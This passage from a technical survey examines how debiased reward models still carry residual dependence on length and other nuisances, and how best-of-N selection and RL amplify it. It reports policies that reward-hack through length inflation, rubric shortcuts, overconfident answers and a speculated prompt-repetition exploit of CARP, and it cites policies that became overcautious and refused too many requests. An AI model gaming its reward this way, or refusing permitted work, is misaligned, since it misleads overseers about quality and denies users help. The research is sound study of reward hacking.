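The bottleneck on k contributed little on familiar data. Removing it lowered accuracy on the prefix test by 0.5 points, compared with 3.3 points for removing the adversary and 6.7 for removing the bottleneck on d. On the four other datasets, removing the bottleneck on k lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, about as much as removing the adversary. The terms that act on the discarded latent therefore affect the kept reward, but it isn't clear from these experiments how.

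In a further experiment, reported in the appendix, Yang and colleagues replaced the final answer in solutions to mathematics problems without changing the working. When a correct answer became wrong, CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model and 29.1% for InfoRM. When a wrong answer became correct, CausalRM's reward rose in 86.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the reward depends on the answer, but it could also depend on length, and they did not make corresponding edits to length.

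They also prove that, under certain conditions, k recovers the true causes of the reward up to a reversible transformation. One condition is that k has the same distribution in every environment, where the environments differ only in their spurious features. The training loss does not use environments and has no term that enforces this condition, so the theorem assumes much of the invariance that developers would want to establish. The theorem also assumes that spurious features have no effect on the reward once the true causes are known. If raters favour length, length is one of the causes of their labels.

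The appendices include no probe of the kept latent k for length or the prefix, so k may still encode length in directions that the linear head weights only slightly.

### Constraints and tests compared

| Method | Discarded after training | What acts on the kept reward | Tests for the nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ODIN* | Length head | Penalty on correlation with length | Pooled correlations; accuracy by which response is longer |
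| Zhao and colleagues | Network that predicts reward from length | Penalty on correlation with a fitted curve | Accuracy by which response is longer; reward plotted against length |
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing | Penalty on differences in distribution between bins | Length at each rank for the same prompt; phrases used by the policy |
| Shen and colleagues | Bias-only expert | Only the shared ranking loss | Pooled correlations |
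| *InfoRM* | Nothing | General bottleneck | Length groups and prefix test, both run by Yang and colleagues |
| Yang and colleagues | Second latent and its adversary | General bottleneck; indirect effects of the adversary | Length groups; prefix test; edited final answers |

A program can add or remove a fixed prefix exactly, so developers could also test counterfactual invariance to the prefix one response at a time. The double rewriting in *RATE* could estimate the average effect of length. Developers can run the pairwise calculation on any labelled set of comparisons, since it uses only each pair's rewards and lengths.

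## What optimisation does to a reward with residual dependence

A classifier's errors matter in proportion to how often the inputs it gets wrong occur. A reward model's errors can matter more, because policy training searches for the responses the model scores highest. Those responses may be rare or absent in the data developers used to measure the reward's dependence on length. A dependence too weak to affect accuracy on ordinary comparisons can therefore change the policy substantially.

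The test is easier in one respect, because policy training uses only the scalar reward r. A nuisance that a probe can recover from h does no direct harm if the head doesn't use it. But the head must not use it for any response the policy could write, including those unlike the test data. A direction with a weight of 0.01 hardly matters while its activation stays between −1 and 1, but it adds 1 point to the reward if the policy finds responses that push the activation to 100.

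### How selection amplifies a weak correlation

The simplest way to optimise a reward is to sample several responses to a prompt and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose reward and length are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.1, and measure both in standard deviations from their means. Then

L = 0.1r + e

where e is independent of r. The highest of 64 independent normal rewards averages 2.34, so the selected responses are on average 0.1 × 2.34 ≈ 0.23 standard deviations longer than usual, although length accounts for only 1% of the variance in reward. With 1,024 samples, the increase is about 0.32.

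Reinforcement learning can move the policy further. Developers usually restrain it with a penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy π₀. The best policy under this penalty is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

for a response y to a prompt x. In the normal example, this raises mean length by Cov(r, L)/β, which is a full standard deviation at β = 0.1.

The formula also depends on the scale of the reward, since halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. A policy trained with a debiased reward model whose scores vary less may therefore produce shorter responses only because the optimisation is weaker. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that ranking accuracy can't detect this, because rescaling the scores doesn't change their ranking.

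### Zero correlation with unequal tails

Selecting for high reward can favour long responses even when reward and length are uncorrelated. Suppose half of the responses are short, with rewards distributed as N(0, 1), and half are long, with rewards distributed as N(0, 4), which has a standard deviation of 2. Both groups have a mean reward of 0, so the correlation is zero. About 2.3% of long responses score above 4, compared with 0.003% of short ones, so more than 99% of the responses scoring above 4 are long. The highest-scoring of 64 randomly drawn responses is long about 98% of the time.

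The KL-regularised policy behaves similarly. The average of exp(r/β) for a normal reward with mean 0 and variance σ² is exp(σ²/(2β²)), so training multiplies the odds of a long response by exp(3/(2β²)). The policy writes long responses 82% of the time at β = 1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.5.

In this example, the penalties in *ODIN* and in Zhao and colleagues' bias fitting would both be zero, but a penalty on differences between whole distributions would not. If reward and length are fully independent among the starting policy's responses to each prompt, neither best-of-N selection nor the formula above changes the distribution of length.

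### When the policy's responses differ from the test data

Whether a reward is independent of a nuisance variable depends on the data as well as the reward, which is also why marginal independence can fail when base rates change. Suppose the reward is q + 0.3L, where quality q and length L each have variance 1. In the test data, longer answers are slightly worse, with a covariance of −0.3 between q and L. The covariance of reward and length is then −0.3 + 0.3 = 0, so the reward model passes a test for correlation with length. If quality and length are unrelated in the policy's responses, the covariance of reward and length is 0.3 and their correlation is 0.29. Picking the best of 64 responses by reward would then raise mean length by about 0.67 standard deviations.

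*Reward Bias Substitution* proves a general result of this kind. No score calculated on a fixed test distribution can tell whether a correction has removed a bias, shifted it to another feature or gone too far, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. The proof uses a reward that is a weighted sum of normally distributed features, r = c·φ. Training moves the average features by

Σc/β

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features in the starting policy's responses. The test data can reveal c but not Σ, so the same reward model can have different effects on different policies. The paper constructs four starting policies for which the test scores are identical and the outcomes differ.

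### Length during policy training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) that, beyond a certain point, further training keeps raising the reward while true quality stalls or falls. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues studied response length and tried subtracting a fixed multiple of it from the reward.

Response length still grows quickly when training does nothing to limit it. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training with GRPO, which scores each response relative to a group of responses to the same prompt, doubled Qwen3-8B's average response length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the rewards within each group kept the average at 1,178 tokens, while the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

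Responses can grow longer during training even when the reward does not favour length. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes a rapid increase in length that came mostly from the model's written reasoning, which the reward model never saw. Longer reasoning may have earned higher rewards by improving the final answer. A length adjustment within each group still cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy, so much of the extra reasoning was unnecessary.

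Zhao and colleagues compared debiased reward models under two kinds of optimisation: picking the best of eight responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses. For DPO, the reward model chose the preferred response in each pair. The table gives average response lengths in tokens.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, best of 8 | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | Gemma2-9B, best of 8 | Gemma2-9B, DPO |
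|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 148 | 254 | 179 | 267 |
| Fixed length penalty | 144 | 227 | 158 | 250 |
| *ODIN* | 115 | 244 | 168 | 214 |
| Bias fitting | 125 | 174 | 123 | 189 |

For Qwen, *ODIN* shortened the best-of-eight responses by 22% but the DPO responses by only 4%, so success under one kind of optimisation is weak evidence of success under another. Bias fitting had the highest win rate in all four columns after correction for the judge's preference for length.

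The clearest evidence about residual dependence comes from work on mathematics problems, where the reward predicted correctness rather than human preference. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether a solution would be correct, froze it, and used its score as the reward. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, the score correlated with length at −0.43. In an early run that used the raw score as the reward, the policy's responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and its accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

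They then subtracted a curve for the effect of length, estimated separately for correct and incorrect solutions. Four runs applied different amounts of this correction. The correction's strength is its spread among responses to one problem, as a percentage of the score gap between correct and incorrect solutions. They measured accuracy on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, where the starting policy scored 21.2%.

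| Strength of correction | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The policy moved in whichever direction the remaining dependence favoured, and the strongest correction led to the longest responses. The runs lasted 87 to 257 steps with no KL penalty, so the exact figures would differ in a more restrained setup.

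Li and colleagues solved most of the problem by replacing the corrected score with a reward of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Length then stayed within 13% of its starting value for 310 steps. With a threshold but no length correction, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps. The unequal-variance example shows why a cap helps. If rewards above 1 count as 1 and all others as 0, about 16% of short responses and 31% of long ones succeed. Even a policy that writes only successful responses, in their original proportions, would then write long ones 66% of the time, instead of almost always.

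### From one nuisance to another

Correcting a reward for one nuisance can increase another. Suppose the only features in the formula Σc/β are length and confidence, each with variance 1, and their covariance is −0.4 because confident answers contain fewer qualifications and so tend to be shorter. A penalty of 0.5 on length gives c = (−0.5, 0), which lowers mean length by 0.5/β and raises mean confidence by 0.2/β, even though confidence has no weight in the reward.

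*Reward Bias Substitution* reports a similar outcome. It trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each value of λ. Raising λ from 0 to 8 reduced average length from 204 to 170 tokens and left accuracy on multiple-choice questions unchanged. But the model's stated confidence in its answers to trivia questions rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on them fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, both stayed close to their values before training.

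The penalty therefore caused the damage, but the explanation is less certain. The rise in confidence is small, the 95% interval for the final accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, and the experiment did not directly test whether the policy gained reward by sounding more confident. The paper also cites a different outcome from Miao and colleagues, whose policies became overcautious and refused too many requests after training with a fixed length penalty. Miao and colleagues showed this with examples but did not measure it against an unpenalised policy.

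In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a shift from formatting to length. They trained eight altered copies of a reward model, changing how much it valued headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of resources. None of the changes targeted length, but response length grew out of control with the two copies that rewarded summaries more and headers less. With one copy, 48% of responses reached the maximum length, and with the other, 30% did.

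For the other six copies, Wang and colleagues predicted the effects before training. They calculated each feature's covariance with the change in reward among the policy's responses to the same prompt, then averaged this over prompts. The averages explained 82% of the changes after 200 steps. A forecast based on how much each copy valued the features explained only 50%, mainly because it missed changes in length. The 82% excludes the two runaway cases, under a rule set in advance, so the method remains unproven in the cases where a forecast would have been most useful.

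A policy can exploit only features it can produce. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), use of the rewarded shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of its first appearance in almost every run. The exception was a rigid format, which the paper suggests was too difficult for the small Qwen3-4B policy to produce reliably. A more capable policy may therefore exploit a bias that a weaker one could not.

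### Training on altered comparisons

Some remedies change the reward model's training comparisons, so they act on the kept reward without an extra head. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds comparisons that include responses written for other prompts. If neither response was written for the prompt, *RRM* labels the pair a tie, so the reward model can't fit that label by preferring the longer response.

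CROME, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, adds two kinds of pairs. For the first, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. For the second, CROME attaches two answers to an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie, with the loss

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between their rewards. This loss is lowest at Δ = 0. Developers don't have to name any nuisance, because the answers differ in length, tone and whatever else happens to vary.

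The ties do not guarantee that the reward ignores these differences when the answers are relevant. Suppose the reward is relevance × (quality + length), where relevance is 0 or 1. Two answers to an unrelated prompt then both score 0, so they tie as the loss requires, but the longer of two relevant answers of equal quality still scores higher. The rewritten pairs may even teach a preference for length if improving an answer usually makes it longer. Srivastava and colleagues' theory assumes that the qualities that matter do not affect the nuisances, although they give an example in which length changes with clarity.

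The table compares accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. The last two rows come from *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which calls its method CARP. The two groups used different training data and averaged the categories differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

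| Reward model | Ordinary | RRM | CROME | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, judging pairs directly | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% | not tested |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% | not tested |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry (Lu and colleagues) | 83.2% | 85.9% | not tested | 86.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry (Lu and colleagues) | 72.5% | 75.5% | not tested | 74.5% |

Srivastava and colleagues also used CROME to pick the best of several responses, and GPT-4 compared its picks with those of the ordinary reward model. CROME won 28.1% of comparisons and lost 13.9% when choosing from four responses, and won 44.8% and lost 21.9% when choosing from 32. Wins and losses both rose because ties became rarer. Excluding ties, CROME won 67% of comparisons in each case, so its advantage stayed the same under stronger selection. These tests show better choices overall, but they do not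 isolate the effect of length or include reinforcement learning.

### A decoder that predicts the prompt

CARP uses another component that developers discard after training. Lu and colleagues first train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response. They expect the squared error, s, to be low for responses that address the prompt and unaffected by features such as padding. They then train the reward model with

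loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) + k[s(preferred) − s(rejected)])

where k is a positive weight. The structure is that of a product of experts, with the decoder's error in place of the bias-only model. Let r₀ be the reward that ordinary training would produce. To fit the same preferences, r + ks must equal r₀, so

r = r₀ − ks

The kept reward still penalises s after the decoder is dropped. CARP therefore uses the auxiliary term to add a dependence that developers want, whereas a bias-only model is used to remove an unwanted one.

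The new term does not necessarily remove the old dependence on length, because

Cov(r, L) = Cov(r₀, L) − k Cov(s, L)

Lu and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.0095 between s and length. If that also held among responses to the same prompt, the reward's covariance with length would hardly change, and the added variation in the reward would only dilute the correlation. But their decoder had a lower error on the original response than on its rewrite in 87.7% of pairs. Half of the rewrites were longer and half were more sycophantic. The error may therefore rise with padding when the prompt is fixed, although a single rewrite can also introduce other changes that a decoder could detect.

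When CARP picked the best of eight responses, average length fell from 1,667 to 1,611 characters, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%. In a test with longer and shorter rewrites of the same helpful answers, where a model unaffected by length would have 50% accuracy, the ordinary model had 24.6% and CARP had 48.0%.

Like CROME, CARP needs no list of nuisances, but its theory assumes that the nuisances are independent of the prompt. Sycophancy violates this assumption, since agreeing with a user requires knowing the user's opinion. A policy could also learn to exploit CARP by repeating the prompt, since such a response would probably be easy to decode. Lu and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that CARP may favour answers that are on topic but wrong, and that refusals of harmful requests can look off topic. Accuracy on safety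 comparisons fell from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller one.

### Measuring dependence on the policy's own responses

Developers can also estimate the dependence using responses from the policy they are about to train. This isn't enough if the estimate pools different prompts, as the smooth-curve correction in *Reward Bias Substitution* did. The same best-of-64 tests included a second correction, which projected out of h the average difference between long and short responses to the same prompt. Both corrections used the policy's own responses. The table gives the average size of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length across five reward models.

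| Prompts | No correction | Smooth curve | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions) | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |

For four of the five reward models, the responses selected after the projection beat those selected without it on AlpacaEval, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. For the fifth, the win rate was 46.2%, so weakening the dependence on length did not always improve the responses.

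An estimate also goes out of date as the policy changes. Li and colleagues fitted their correction and threshold once, on 512 of the starting policy's solutions. At first, the share of solutions that received a reward was 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. By step 300, the gap had grown to between 4.5 and 5.4 points. Wang and colleagues recalculated their covariances at a later checkpoint and found that the incentive to produce a feature could grow or change sign after they had lowered the reward for it. Developers would therefore need to repeat the measurement during training.

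Repeated measurement still covers only the features that developers choose to measure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes sycophancy as relatively straightforward to reduce with a reliable detector of agreement, but developers can't build a detector for a nuisance they haven't identified. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough about other features to rule out substitution. It also cites an automated audit of the reward model from its GRPO experiment. The audit found 10 attributes that the model rewarded but a stronger judge disfavoured, including three spaces between words, which few developers would think to check.

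Wang and colleagues' forecast partly avoids this problem by using the gap between the training reward and the scores of two stronger reward models instead of a named feature. The covariance of this gap with a proposed change in reward predicts whether the policy will exploit the new reward more, whatever features it uses to do so. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranked the changes almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the artificial changes had reversed, although three real upgrades of the reward model kept their predicted order. The method also can't detect a nuisance that the stronger reward models score just as highly.
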